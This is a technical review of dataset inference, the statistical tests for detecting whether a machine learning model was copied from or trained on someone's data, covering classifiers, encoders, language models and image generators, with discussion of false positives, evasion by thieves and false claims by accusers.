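Dziedzic, Duan and colleagues (2022) adapted the test to encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers instead of a label, in *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models*. They note that the original training and test sets of SVHN, a collection of house numbers, do not follow the same distribution, which violates the assumption behind dataset inference. They cite *Failing Loudly*, a 2019 study of dataset shift by Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, as evidence.

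Papernot co-wrote both this paper and the 2021 paper that introduced the test. Maini and colleagues had used the official SVHN sets as their private and public samples, so by the later paper's standard their experiment did not meet the test's requirements.

The violation doesn't seem to have caused false positives in 2021. The SVHN model trained without the owner's data had a slightly negative gap, which suggests that any bias made theft harder to detect. But a bias in the other direction could have produced a false positive.

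Dziedzic and colleagues proposed a protocol that would prevent this. A trusted third-party arbitrator pools all the data and randomly divides it into a training set for the owner's model and a private validation set. The test later uses the whole validation set as its public samples, along with an equal number of training samples. For SVHN, the researchers merged the official sets and drew 80% of the images for training and 20% for testing.

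The random division makes the two groups exchangeable, provided the code treats them alike and the suspect model has trained on neither. But an owner who has already trained on everything can't create such a validation set, because any photographs collected later may differ in season, camera or subject. This weakens one of the advantages originally claimed for dataset inference, that owners could apply it to models already in use.

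The protocol is the clearest response to false positives from any of the original authors, although it doesn't discuss the split-half experiments. Szyller and colleagues thank Maini and colleagues for feedback on their paper but don't say what the feedback was. Dziedzic and colleagues accept that their version could also mistakenly flag an independent encoder as stolen.

### Consequences for the 2021 results

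The honest competitor's gap is a baseline that the original experiments lacked. The table compares it with the Blind Walk gaps that Maini and colleagues reported for copies made without the private photographs. Neither paper makes this comparison.

| Model | CIFAR10 gap | CIFAR100 gap |
|---|---|---|
| Honest competitor (Szyller and colleagues) | 1.14 | 0.32 |
| Extracted from labels (Maini and colleagues) | 1.006 | 0.107 |
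| Extracted from full outputs (Maini and colleagues) | 1.048 | 0.184 |
| Data-free distillation (Maini and colleagues) | 0.406 | 0.405 |

On both datasets, the extracted copies had slightly smaller gaps than the honest model. The comparison is rough because Szyller and colleagues trained each model on half as many photographs and used a different scorer. Still, the extracted copies had a much larger gap on CIFAR10 than on CIFAR100, and so did the honest model, whose developer stole nothing. The copies' gaps may therefore have little or nothing to do with the owner's model.

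The evidence for the other thefts is less doubtful. Fine-tuned copies and new architectures trained on the private photographs had gaps well above the honest model's on both datasets. Distillation on the private photographs, however, produced a gap below the honest model's on CIFAR10 and above it on CIFAR100. The SVHN evidence on extraction is also stronger. Only the copy had a positive gap, and a difference between the private and public samples would probably have affected the honest model too.

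### Which honest developers are at risk

Szyller and colleagues describe two companies that buy training data from the same vendor, which generates a separate synthetic dataset for each client from one distribution, such as financial records for a region. Neither company has stolen anything, but their models learn from nearly interchangeable data. Developers who work separately on the same narrow problem can also end up with such similar data. Szyller and colleagues conclude that dataset inference is suitable only for owners whose data come from a "definitively unique distribution".

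By the exchangeability argument, the risk of flagging an honest model depends mostly on where the owner gets the public samples. Suppose one of the vendor's clients sets aside a random tenth of its purchase before training and uses those records as the public samples. The rival's model was trained on neither part, so its margins should be distributed the same way on both, and the test will flag it at about the chosen false positive rate.

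The same client might instead compare its purchased records with a free public dataset. The rival's model has learned from the vendor's style of data, so it may well be more confident on the client's private records than on the public ones. The test then produces a large gap and a tiny p-value for the honest rival, while a company that bought its data elsewhere may not be flagged. This risk grows as a competitor's sources more closely resemble the owner's. Hospitals with the same make of scanner and firms that photograph the same products could both face it.

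An owner needs to set aside a random portion of their data even if the data is unique. Comparable public samples may be especially hard to obtain for an unusual collection.

Holding a private portion of training data bought from a vendor does not prevent false accusations if the vendor sells the same records, or near-copies of them, to several clients, including the rival, because the rival's model has then trained on some of the owner's private samples.

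Szyller and colleagues point out that false positives also cost the accuser money. An owner will probably run the cheap black-box test first and use the result to decide whether to sue, so a false alarm can start an expensive case against the wrong company. Before suing, the owner could repeat the split-half experiment on its own data by training one model on each half and testing the second as a suspect. If the test flags that model, the owner has no grounds for trusting the test against anyone else.

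## Missed thefts, dishonest accusers and the cost of revealing data

Dataset inference detects theft only through a difference in margins between private and public samples. It can therefore miss a theft if the thief's training method makes those margins similar, even if all the model's training data was stolen.

Adversarial training can narrow the gap between a model's margins on private and public samples. Developers use it to protect classifiers against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes. They train the model on altered versions of the training photographs until it labels those correctly too. Ordinary training mainly enlarges the margins of the training examples, but a model trained to ignore small changes may also ignore them in photographs outside its training set, which would enlarge those margins too.

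### A model trained on stolen data that went undetected

Szyller and colleagues trained a "thief's" model on all of the owner's private photographs. It had the same architecture and settings as the owner's model and differed only in its training method. They ran the test with Blind Walk and ten private samples, and averaged the results over five runs.

| Model | CIFAR10 accuracy | CIFAR10 gap (p-value) | CIFAR100 accuracy | CIFAR100 gap (p-value) |
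|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's own model | 92% | 1.59 ($10^{-21}$) | 73% | 1.58 ($10^{-31}$) |
| Thief's model, adversarially trained | 86% | 0.12 (0.15) | 60% | 0.11 (0.43) |

The owner would have had to return "inconclusive" on both datasets.

Longer walks did not restore detection. Szyller and colleagues raised the limit from 50 steps to 100 and then 200, which increased the average change to a photograph from 0.12 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap stayed between 0.10 and 0.14, and no p-value fell below 0.08. This is not surprising, because even the original walks had changed the photographs about three times as much as the adversarial training did.

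More private samples might have helped. If the gap and the scatter stayed the same, a single t-test would reach a p-value of 0.01 with about 50 private samples on CIFAR10 and about 1,700 on CIFAR100. These rough figures are probably too low, because the harmonic mean tends to make the evidence look stronger than it is. On CIFAR10 the extra samples would be of little use to the owner, because the honest competitor in the split-half experiment had a gap nearly ten times the thief's.

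It isn't clear that adversarial training removes the difference in margins. The scorer was trained on the owner's ordinary model, and the thief's model may have had such different margins that the scorer could no longer tell private samples from public ones. An earlier experiment in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (Szyller and Asokan, 2022) gives some support to this explanation. The owner's own model was adversarially trained, to the same strength on CIFAR10, and the test still gave a p-value below $10^{-30}$. The scorer was apparently trained on that adversarially trained model. An owner could therefore try training the scorer on both kinds of model, but Szyller and colleagues don't report trying this. The experiment is limited evidence, because on CIFAR10 the test can produce tiny p-values for models that never used the private samples.

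Szyller and colleagues showed the missed theft only in black-box testing. They did not try MinGD, the gradient search that an owner can run with full access to the suspect model. They argue that extracted copies could escape detection in the same way, but report no experiment on this. They also report no results for a thief who takes an exact copy of the model, and note that such a thief may lack the data to retrain it.

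### What hiding the theft cost

Maini and colleagues argued in 2021 that detection "gracefully degrades" as a thief does more to disguise a copy, and that the disguise would probably make the copy less accurate.

In these experiments, hiding the theft reduced accuracy about as much as losing half the data would. The error rate rose from 8% to 14% on CIFAR10 and from 27% to 40% on CIFAR100. With 50,000 stolen photographs, the thief did no better on CIFAR10, and clearly worse on CIFAR100, than the honest competitor in the split-half experiment did with 25,000.

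The theft can still be profitable. The thief paid nothing to collect or label the photographs, and a model with 86% accuracy may be good enough to sell. Adversarial training also makes a model more resistant to attack, which some customers would pay for. The loss of accuracy may be shrinking, as Szyller and colleagues cite later methods that lose less. In an experiment on a different question, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, measured a drop in accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1% on CIFAR10. They put the training time at 3 to 30 times the usual, which matters more for a large model than for a small image classifier.

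The idea that detection fades gradually has less support. Szyller and colleagues tested only one strength of adversarial training, which was enough to eliminate overwhelming evidence of theft. Their experiment doesn't show how much accuracy a thief would lose by using just enough adversarial training to escape detection.

### Does differential privacy defeat the test?

Differential privacy limits how much any single example can influence a trained model. A training algorithm $A$ satisfies it if, for any two training sets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one example and any set of models $Q$,

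$$\Pr[A(S) \in Q] \le e^{\epsilon} \Pr[A(S') \in Q] + \delta.$$

A smaller $\epsilon$ means stronger privacy, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failures. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and negligible $\delta$, adding or removing one person's record can make any outcome at most 1.105 times as likely. The usual method, DP-SGD, caps each example's effect on every training step and adds random noise.

Differential privacy limits the traces that individual training examples leave in a model, so it could weaken dataset inference, which relies on them. Maini and colleagues suggested in 2021 that their test would still work at the values of $\epsilon$ developers actually use. The test pools many private samples, so they expected that defeating it would take an even smaller $\epsilon$ than defeating membership inference. This is mathematically possible because replacing 50 examples can change the likelihood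 of an outcome by a factor of up to $e^{50\epsilon}$, which is about 148 for $\epsilon = 0.1$.

Szyller and Asokan later ran the test on models trained with differential privacy at $\epsilon = 3$. The p-value was below about $10^{-30}$ on all three datasets, as it had been without differential privacy. These models were still 98% accurate on MNIST and 86% on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR10, accuracy fell from 92% to 38%, so few owners would want that model.

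The CIFAR10 result seems too strong, because a model that gets most photographs wrong, and whose training limited the effect of each one, is unlikely to have memorised its training set to that degree. The same paper reports that the test flagged an honest CIFAR10 model with a p-value of $10^{-12}$. Some of the apparent evidence may therefore have come from a difference between the private and public samples that was unrelated to training. An honest model trained with the same $\epsilon$ would have been a useful control.

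*VeriDIP* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2023) took up the 2021 question for a related test that pools membership guesses instead of margins. It calculated the smallest p-value that differential privacy would allow. With ten private samples from CIFAR10 and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that value is 0.156, so no attack could prove theft at the 1% level. With $\epsilon = 0.5$ it is about $10^{-14}$, and the paper reports that its test still works at that setting. If the membership guesses were as good as the privacy guarantee allows, then by the paper's formula an owner facing $\epsilon = 0.1$ could get below 1% by revealing about 53 samples instead of ten, which fits the 2021 argument about pooling.

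A thief might also try to hide a theft by training with differential privacy (DP-SGD). *Dataset Ownership Verification in Contrastive Pre-trained Models* (2025) tested this on encoders and got p-values of 0.01 or less with and without DP-SGD, although in one case the p-value rose from $10^{-27}$ to $10^{-14}$. But the privacy setting was $\epsilon = 50$, which allows a single example to change the probability of a training outcome by a factor of $e^{50}$, so it guarantees almost no privacy.

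The 2021 hypothesis is therefore plausible for moderate privacy settings, but the direct evidence for dataset inference comes from an experiment that could not separate the effects of memorisation from those of other differences between the samples.

### Accusers who prepare false evidence

A company could knowingly accuse an innocent competitor of theft to force its model off the market. Liu and colleagues studied 16 schemes for proving model ownership and found that most research on them had considered dishonest suspects but not dishonest accusers. In these schemes the accuser chooses the evidence, and the judge checks mainly whether the suspect model responds to it as a stolen model would.

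A dishonest accuser can frame an independent model because separately trained models for the same task often respond alike to the same altered inputs. The accuser alters the "private" samples so that their own model places them unusually far from its decision boundaries. An independent model will often do the same, producing the gap between private and public margins that the test treats as a sign of theft.

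Liu and colleagues made it as hard as they could for an accuser to make a false claim. They assumed that the accuser must deposit a cryptographic commitment, which works like a dated, sealed envelope, before the suspect model exists, so the accuser can't adapt the evidence to that model. False claims still succeeded against all six schemes they tested, including dataset inference.

The gap for dataset inference is reported on a normalised scale, where 100% is the strongest evidence of theft. The copies in the table are fine-tuned versions of the accuser's model.

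| Evidence and suspect model | CIFAR10 | Ten ImageNet classes | Photographs of faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest evidence, highest-scoring independent model | 90.0% | 76.5% | 20.0% |
| Honest evidence, lowest-scoring copy | 72.8% | 62.6% | 8.2% |
| False evidence, independent model with different training data | 99.1–100% | 100% | 99.9% |

The face result is the most convincing. The suspect was Amazon's Rekognition, a commercial service whose architecture and training data Liu and colleagues didn't know. Its score was 0.0% with honest evidence and 99.9% with false evidence.

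On CIFAR10, an independent model could score 90% even with honest evidence, so the accuser had little need to cheat. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the false positives that Szyller and colleagues had found. On all three datasets, the highest-scoring independent model scored higher than the lowest-scoring copy, so no threshold could have classified every model correctly.

Producing false evidence also takes little computing. For CIFAR10, it took a little over three hours on one graphics processor, mostly to train ten auxiliary models. The accuser's own model can be poor. On CIFAR10, one with 75% accuracy was enough to incriminate a suspect model with 86.3% accuracy under a mid-range threshold. However, the accuser needs data from the same distribution as the suspect's, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that false claims may not work against models trained on rare or private data.

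### Which safeguards work for dataset inference

Liu and colleagues' most useful proposal for dataset inference is that the judge train several independent models and test the evidence on them. If the evidence also marks these models as stolen, the judge rejects the claim. The judge has to pay for the training and find suitable data that comes from neither party. Liu and colleagues also warn that an accuser could learn about the judge's models by making repeated claims, then prepare evidence that doesn't mark them as stolen. The judge would therefore have to limit the number of claims or charge for them.

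This check would also catch honest mistakes. If an owner had chosen poor public samples in good faith, the test would flag the judge's models too, and the owner would rightly lose the case. On CIFAR10, with the samples researchers have generally used, many genuine owners would probably lose.

Two other proposals are to have the judge rather than the accuser choose the evidence, or to have the accuser supply a cryptographic proof of having followed the procedure. Neither helps dataset inference if the accuser tampered with the training set beforehand, because the judge would be choosing from tampered data and the proof would show only that the accuser followed the procedure on tampered data.

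A suspect could also use adversarial training to protect against false accusations. In Liu and colleagues' CIFAR10 experiment, it cut the success rate of false evidence from 94.3% to 32.5%. Those figures are for schemes based on wrong labels, and Liu and colleagues give none for dataset inference. Still, an honest developer may have good reason to use the same training that can hide a theft, so a court shouldn't treat its use as a sign of guilt.

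The commitment also needs a date, because without one an accuser can wait for the suspect model to appear and tailor the evidence to that model alone. The judge would not detect this by testing the evidence on its own models. Timestamping requires a trusted third party or a blockchain, and Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model with such a timestamp.

For encoders, Dziedzic and colleagues proposed that an arbitrator randomly split the data into two groups. This would probably stop this kind of tampering, because alterations made before the split would affect both groups equally. Liu and colleagues don't discuss this defence. The arbitrator would have to keep a sealed copy of the data and use it in the test, so that the accuser couldn't alter the private samples after the split. However, every owner would have to involve the arbitrator before training, even though most will never have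 a dispute.

### Every query shows someone a private sample

Black-box testing exposes the owner's private samples to the suspect model's operator, so Maini and colleagues limit how many the owner may reveal. This exposure may matter little for photographs of trucks, but Szyller and colleagues point to healthcare and insurance, where data protection law requires owners to disclose as little as possible. Differential privacy doesn't solve this problem because it only limits what the model leaks about a patient, and here the owner sends the patient's record directly to the operator.

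Revealed samples also lose some of their value as evidence. The operator can store them and recognise them in a later test. It can also add the public samples to its training data, which would shrink the gap between private and public margins. An owner who wants to test the same operator again should therefore use new private and public samples.

Hu and colleagues tried to reduce the exposure. Their test needs one query per sample, where Blind Walk can need 1,500, so an operator is less likely to notice it, but it uses the model's confidence and not just its label. It can also focus on the samples that leave the strongest trace. On CIFAR10, five of these were enough to detect every stolen model at the 1% level, compared with 23 to 87 random ones. But every thief in their experiments had trained on 40% of the owner's private photographs, even in the extraction case, which made these thefts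 easier to detect than extraction with other images.

Finding those samples required training 100 additional models. The samples that leave the strongest trace are also likely to be unusual, and in a hospital's data they might belong to the patients an outsider could most easily identify. Revealing five such records isn't necessarily better for privacy than revealing 50 ordinary ones.

### Arbitrators and encrypted queries

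A neutral arbitrator, such as the court Maini and colleagues had in mind, can run the test on its own computers so that the suspect model's operator doesn't see the private samples. *Membership is Ownership* (2026), which proposes an ownership test for image generators, similarly assumes that the verifier is a copyright judge or court with full access to both models and that the owner's evidence set is a company secret.

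The suspect, who may be innocent, has to hand over a valuable model. The owner also takes a risk. Hu and colleagues note that giving training data or model parameters to a third party can harm the owner or the people who contributed the data. A court is unlikely to order access without some evidence, so the owner would probably have to run the black-box test first and reveal private samples before any arbitrator is involved.

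Encryption could protect the samples at that earlier stage. In oblivious inference, the operator's computer calculates the model's answer from an encrypted photograph, and only the owner can read the photograph or the answer. Szyller and colleagues mention this as a possible remedy, but every party would have to change its software, including the suspected thief, who has good reason to refuse. The calculations are also much slower than unencrypted ones, and Blind Walk would need thousands of them.

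Encrypted queries would also stop an innocent operator from inspecting the samples for signs of tampering. Someone else would have to check the samples before the result could count as evidence, so the owner would still need an arbitrator.

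## Versions for models without class boundaries, 2022 to 2026

The 2021 test works only on classifiers, because a margin is the distance from a sample to the point where the predicted class changes. Many commercial models have no such point. An encoder turns an image into a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers, called a representation, which other programs use for tasks such as search. A small change to the image changes the numbers slightly, but there is no predicted class to change. A language model chooses between tens of thousands of possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), so each token could count as a class. But a sentence can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, as an image can, and most sentences have several acceptable continuations. An image generator outputs a picture and doesn't choose a class.

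Researchers kept the rest of the test but replaced the margin with other measurements expected to differ between a model's training examples and comparable new ones. They then used a t-test to compare the average measurement in the two groups. These measurements are mostly weaker signals than margins, so the tests usually need hundreds or thousands of samples.

### Encoders

Dziedzic and colleagues note that simple substitutes, such as comparing an encoder's loss on training and test images, don't work, because encoders overfit less than classifiers. Their 2022 test uses the overall distribution of the representations:

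1. An arbitrator divides the owner's private images into two parts and runs the first part through the suspect encoder.
2. The arbitrator fits a Gaussian mixture to the resulting representations. This is a sum of $J$ bell-shaped clouds, $p(h) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \pi_j\, \mathcal{N}(h; \mu_j, \Sigma_j)$, where $h$ is a representation and each cloud has its own weight $\pi_j$, centre $\mu_j$ and shape $\Sigma_j$.
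3. The arbitrator runs the second part and a set of unseen images through the same encoder and calculates $\log p(h)$ for each image.
4. If the private images have a significantly higher average, with a p-value below 5%, the arbitrator reports the encoder as stolen.

The arbitrator fits a new mixture for each suspect encoder, so the test doesn't need matching classes or a scorer that transfers from the owner's model. Refitting probably also explains why simple disguises failed: the p-values stayed below 0.01 when the thief shuffled the numbers in each representation, added zeros or applied a linear transformation.

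The table gives the p-values, each averaged over three trials. The thieves trained their copies on the owner's encoder outputs for images from various datasets.

| Suspect encoder | Owner trained on CIFAR10 | Owner trained on SVHN | Owner trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's own | $6 \times 10^{-82}$ | $3 \times 10^{-125}$ | $6 \times 10^{-14}$ |
| Copy, CIFAR10 queries | $9 \times 10^{-7}$ | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | $10^{-4}$ |
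| Copy, SVHN queries | 0.04 | $6 \times 10^{-41}$ | $3 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Copy, STL10 queries | 0.01 | $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-4}$ |
| Copy, ImageNet queries | 0.006 | 0.01 | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Independent, trained on CIFAR100 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| Independent, trained on another collection | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

Every verdict was correct at the 5% threshold. The evidence was strongest for copies made by querying the encoder with images from the owner's collection, which most thieves wouldn't have. Results for the other copies of the CIFAR10 encoder were much closer to the threshold.

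The test needs far more private data than the margin test. For CIFAR10, the arbitrator used 25,000 private photographs just to fit the mixture, and for ImageNet the two parts together contained 200,000. The differences it detects are tiny. For the most detectable copy of the CIFAR10 encoder, the test statistic was about 5, which is a difference of 0.07 standard deviations if the arbitrator compared 10,000 images from each group. A test with 50 images would almost certainly miss a difference that small.

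Large samples also make badly chosen comparison images more likely to cause a false positive. With 10,000 images in each group, a difference of 0.033 standard deviations is enough for a p-value of 0.01. Because the arbitrator fits the mixture to private images, anything distinctive about them can raise the likelihood of the second part, even on an encoder that was not stolen. Dziedzic and colleagues reduced this risk for SVHN by randomly redividing the collection.

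However, every independent encoder in these experiments had trained on a different collection from the owner's. The experiments therefore didn't test the honest developer most at risk of a false accusation, one like the competitor in the split-half experiments, who had trained on the other half of the owner's photograph collection.

The p-value generally falls as the thief makes more queries, as Dziedzic and colleagues also report, but not always. When a thief copied the ImageNet encoder using CIFAR10 images, the p-value was 0.003 after 9,000 queries, 0.09 after 30,000, 0.07 after 40,000 and 0.0001 after 50,000. The test would have missed the copies made with 30,000 and 40,000 queries, although their representations were more similar to the original's than the 9,000-query copy's were.

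Later tests measure how well an encoder performs its training task on the owner's data. A contrastive encoder learns to give similar representations to altered versions of the same image, so the 2025 test for such encoders checks whether these representations are unusually similar for the owner's images. Researchers also tried this test against DP-SGD. A masked encoder learns to fill in hidden parts of an input, so the corresponding signal is how well it fills in parts of the owner's data.

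### From copied models to used data

Writers and photographers rarely own a model that somebody could copy, but they want to know whether a company trained its model on their work. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024), by Maini and colleagues, adapted the test to this question for language models, and most later versions have the same purpose.

The change reverses which data must be secret. In 2021, the owner's training examples were private and the comparison samples could be public. When an author suspects that a model was trained on their texts, those texts are usually already published. The comparison ("held-out") texts must be ones that the model can't have trained on, and they must come from the same distribution as the suspect texts. Maini and colleagues suggest using unpublished drafts, which the author must never have posted online.

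Membership inference on language models had seemed to work well enough without pooling. One method, Min-K% Prob, uses only the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability, because texts the model trained on tend to contain fewer very unlikely tokens. On the WikiMIA benchmark, it scored about 0.7 at separating training texts from others, where 0.5 is chance. However, the training texts were older Wikipedia articles, and the others were articles from after the model's training.

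Maini and colleagues tried the method on the Pile, a large text collection already divided into training and validation texts. On Wikipedia articles from the same period, the score fell to about 0.5. They then replaced the older articles in WikiMIA with validation articles, which the model had never trained on. The score was again about 0.7, so the method was distinguishing old articles from new ones.

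Subject matter can have an even larger effect. *WildTrace* (2026) compared membership scores for groups of texts that a model had never trained on, and the scores separated mathematics texts from question-and-answer texts at 0.95.

Comparing vocabulary may not reveal a mismatch between sets of texts. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) includes a version with deliberately mismatched texts, to imitate how researchers built earlier benchmarks. In that version, the average date of the academic papers shifted by nearly nine years, but the measure of differences in wording changed by at most 0.03.

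### Combining 52 weak signals

No single membership score worked on every kind of text in the Pile, so Maini and colleagues combined 52 of them. Many start from perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the model finds a text:

$$\text{perplexity}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log f(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})\right),$$

where $f$ is the probability that the model gives to each of the $N$ tokens after reading those before it. Simple text has low perplexity even if the model has never trained on it. Other scores therefore compare perplexity with the size of the text after compression, with another model's perplexity, or with the perplexity of the same text after adding typing errors or synonyms.

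The arbitrator splits the suspect texts and the held-out texts into two parts each. The first parts train the scorer, here a linear regression that learns how to weight each of the 52 scores, and the second parts go into the t-test. There is no owner's model, so the arbitrator trains the scorer on the suspect model.

In 2021, only larger margins on private samples counted as evidence of theft. The regression removes this safeguard because it can give a score negative weight, and so can use a difference in either direction. If the suspect texts are harder to predict than the held-out ones, the scorer may learn that pattern and treat it as a sign of training.

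On Pythia-12B, a language model trained on the Pile, the test detected training on all 20 subsets using 1,000 texts from each group. The p-value was 0.01 for medical papers from PubMed Central and below 0.001 for every other subset. More than half of the subsets needed only about 100 texts. To check for false positives, Maini and colleagues compared one half of each subset's validation texts with the other half. The p-values ranged from 0.58 to 1.00, all above the threshold of 0.10.

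The values near 1 are less reassuring than they look. Maini and colleagues repeated each test with ten random divisions and combined the p-values by

$$p = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{10}(1 - p_i).$$

The combined p-value can't be smaller than the largest of the ten. Ten p-values of 0.3 combine to 0.97, and even ten of 0.05 combine to 0.40. This rule is much stricter than the harmonic mean used in 2021, where one tiny p-value could dominate. It makes a false positive less likely but also pushes unremarkable results close to 1.

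Maini and colleagues also tried five other ways of preparing the scores, and these produced four false positives in 100 comparisons. They preferred their method partly because it produced none, so the same comparisons can't be an independent check on it.

The arbitrator needs the probability of each token in a text to compute the suspect model's loss. Many public services don't reveal these probabilities, and Maini and colleagues expect a court or other authority to obtain them.

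### Why an author's spare texts may not work

Few authors keep a random sample of their work unpublished. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025), Zhao, Maini and colleagues simulated one who does. They shuffled 1,400 posts by a single blogger and fine-tuned a small language model on 450 of them. They then ran the 2024 test on posts left out of the training, using other left-out posts as the comparison. Every run gave a false positive, with p-values of 0.002 or less.

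A likely cause is that the t-test treats every passage as independent, although each post supplied between 5 and 25 passages, which share a subject and vocabulary. If the scores of passages in the same post have a correlation of 0.1, taking 25 passages from each post makes the variance of the average $1 + 24 \times 0.1 = 3.4$ times as large as it would be if the passages were independent. Zhao and colleagues instead attribute the result to differences in topic between posts, but they had shuffled the posts at random, so the two groups should have been exchangeable.

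The scorer could make this worse by learning to recognise posts, if passages from the same post were in both its training data and the final test. Either way, an author with 1,000 passages from three books has far fewer than 1,000 independent samples. To avoid the problem, an arbitrator would have to keep each post or book together when dividing the texts, and treat it as one unit in the t-test.

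### Writing the comparison texts by machine

Zhao and colleagues address the problem by generating the held-out texts. They cut the suspect documents into passages of at most 64 tokens, shuffle them and divide them into two pools. They train a language model on one pool to imitate the author, then give it the beginning of each passage in the other pool and have it write a new ending. The author's endings serve as the suspect texts and the generated endings as the held-out texts.

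The generated text has to imitate the real text very closely. A small classifier could tell real passages from GPT-4 paraphrases with a score of 0.99, partly because GPT-4 overused words such as "remarkable" and "moreover". With generated endings, the score was only 0.52.

Since a small difference can still cause a false positive, Zhao and colleagues train two classifiers to tell real endings from generated ones. The text-only classifier $c_{\text{text}}$ uses just the words, while the combined classifier $c_{\text{comb}}$ also uses the suspect model's membership scores. Each gives the probability that an ending is generated. The test looks for evidence that

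$$E[c_{\text{comb}}(x_{\text{gen}}) - c_{\text{comb}}(x_{\text{real}})] > E[c_{\text{text}}(x_{\text{gen}}) - c_{\text{text}}(x_{\text{real}})].$$

As an invented example, suppose the text-only classifier gives generated endings an average score of 0.53 and real ones 0.49, while the combined classifier gives them 0.58 and 0.46. The differences are 0.04 and 0.12, and the test counts the extra 0.08 as evidence of training.

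They also force the weights on the membership scores to be positive. Generated text is often simpler than human writing, so a model may predict it more easily. Without the restriction, the combined classifier could use that difference even if the model had never trained on the author's work.

For the blogger, the p-value was 0.01 for posts the model had trained on and 0.13 for unused ones. On 16 subsets of the Pile, all the p-values for training texts were 0.04 or lower. Four of the p-values for unused texts were between 0.06 and 0.09, although Zhao and colleagues write that all were above 0.1. These four are not false positives at their 5% threshold, but they would be at the 10% threshold used in 2024.

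A weakness in the method may explain these four. The combined classifier's extra accuracy proves training only if the text-only classifier has already found every useful difference in the words. The text-only classifier is a small network trained on 2,000 short texts, and the suspect model may be better at recognising unnatural writing. The suspect model's scores would then improve the combined classifier even if the model had not been trained on the author's work. In all four cases, the combined classifier was 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points more accurate than the text-only classifier.

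### How the text tests performed in 2026

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) used both tests to check whether language models had been trained on benchmarks, the standard question sets for measuring a model's abilities. It also tried a third method, which measures how examples from the same dataset affect a model's confidence. Only 201 of the 335 results were correct. The counts for the two dataset inference tests were as follows.

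| Data and models | Real held-out texts | Generated held-out texts |
|---|---|---|
| Four Pile subsets, 2,000 texts each | 28 of 32 | 12 of 32 |
| Three benchmarks, OLMo 2 models | 12 of 18 | 13 of 15 |
| Medical question sets, medical models | 18 of 28 | not tested |
| Polish training data, Polish models | 47 of 66 | not tested |

With real held-out texts, the test did well on the Pile, where both groups came from the same distribution, and missed only the subset of general web pages. On OLMo 2, an open language model with published training data, it correctly flagged the training questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But for all three model sizes it also flagged the training questions of two other benchmarks, MMLU and DROP, although Zarzecki and colleagues say that OLMo 2 was not trained on them. A rule that never flagged anything would have been right in 15 of 18 cases.

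Zarzecki and colleagues used each benchmark's test questions as the held-out set. They suggest that the two sets differ in difficulty, style or construction, as SVHN's official training and test images do.

With generated texts, the test avoided these false positives but mostly failed to detect training. On the Pile, it missed all 16 cases of real training and wrongly flagged four cases without training. A text-only classifier could tell real endings from generated ones with scores of 0.78 to 0.90, so the generator was not good enough. When Zarzecki and colleagues used texts from a generator trained on nearly all of each subset, the test was correct in 23 of 32 cases and missed real training in the other nine.

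The poor result may be partly because they generated endings of 128 tokens, while Zhao and colleagues had kept whole passages to 64 because shorter ones are easier to imitate. The larger obstacle is that a generator needs much more text than a benchmark contains to imitate it convincingly, and an individual author may own no more than that.

### Image generators

A diffusion model generates pictures by removing noise in many small steps. In training, the developer adds random noise to a picture and the model learns to predict it. If $\epsilon$ is the noise, $x_t$ the noisy picture at step $t$ and $f(x_t, t)$ the model's prediction, the error is

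$$\|\epsilon - f(x_t, t)\|^2.$$

This error tends to be slightly smaller for pictures the model trained on, but the difference is almost useless for telling whether a single picture was in the training data. *CDI* (Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues, 2024) tested existing membership attacks on eight diffusion models and found that the best one identified at most 5.6% of training pictures at a 1% false positive rate.

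Their test combines these attacks with three new measurements. The first is the model's error at ten noise levels. The second destroys the parts of a picture that matter most to the model's prediction and measures how well the model restores them. The third, which usually helped the least, adapts an earlier finding that a classifier's label is harder to change for training examples than for new ones. It alters the noisy picture to minimize the error, then records the remaining error and the size of the alteration.

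The arbitrator compares an artist's published pictures with unpublished ones, training a logistic regression on part of each group and testing the rest. The arbitrator then rotates the roles of the two parts so that every picture is included in the final comparison. With a 1% threshold, the test needed 70 published pictures for one model trained on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and between 300 and 6,000 for six of the others. Models with larger training sets required more. For some models, the test still worked when the developer had used only a fifth of the published pictures.

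When the test was run on pictures the models had not been trained on, the average p-value was about 0.4. Dubiński and colleagues conclude that the test is robust against false positives. But an average doesn't show how often a single test would give a p-value below 0.01, and both groups of pictures in these experiments came from established research collections. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that an artist could use sketches of released works as the unpublished pictures. Sketches differ visibly from finished pictures, so using them could easily cause a false positive.

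The arbitrator also has to see the model's noise predictions, which a service that returns only finished pictures doesn't reveal. The test needs fewer pictures if the arbitrator can see the model's internals as well.

The same approach works for models that generate images or sound in other ways, with different measurements. *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models* (2025) describes the procedure for audio. *Anchored or Drifting* (2026) added measurements of how an example changes when a model repeatedly processes its own output. These measurements reduced the number of samples needed in 61 of 86 combinations of attack and model, in several cases from 300–500 to under 150.

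### Estimating how much data a developer used

A court may want to know what share of a collection a developer used. Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, estimate this for image generators without any unpublished pictures. They make a paraphrase of each suspect picture with another generator and treat the paraphrases as pictures the model has never used. The membership scores $s$ of the suspect pictures are then a mixture:

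$$p_{\text{suspect}}(s) = \pi\, p_{\text{used}}(s) + (1-\pi)\, p_{\text{unused}}(s).$$

The paraphrases supply $p_{\text{unused}}$, and a statistical procedure estimates the share $\pi$.

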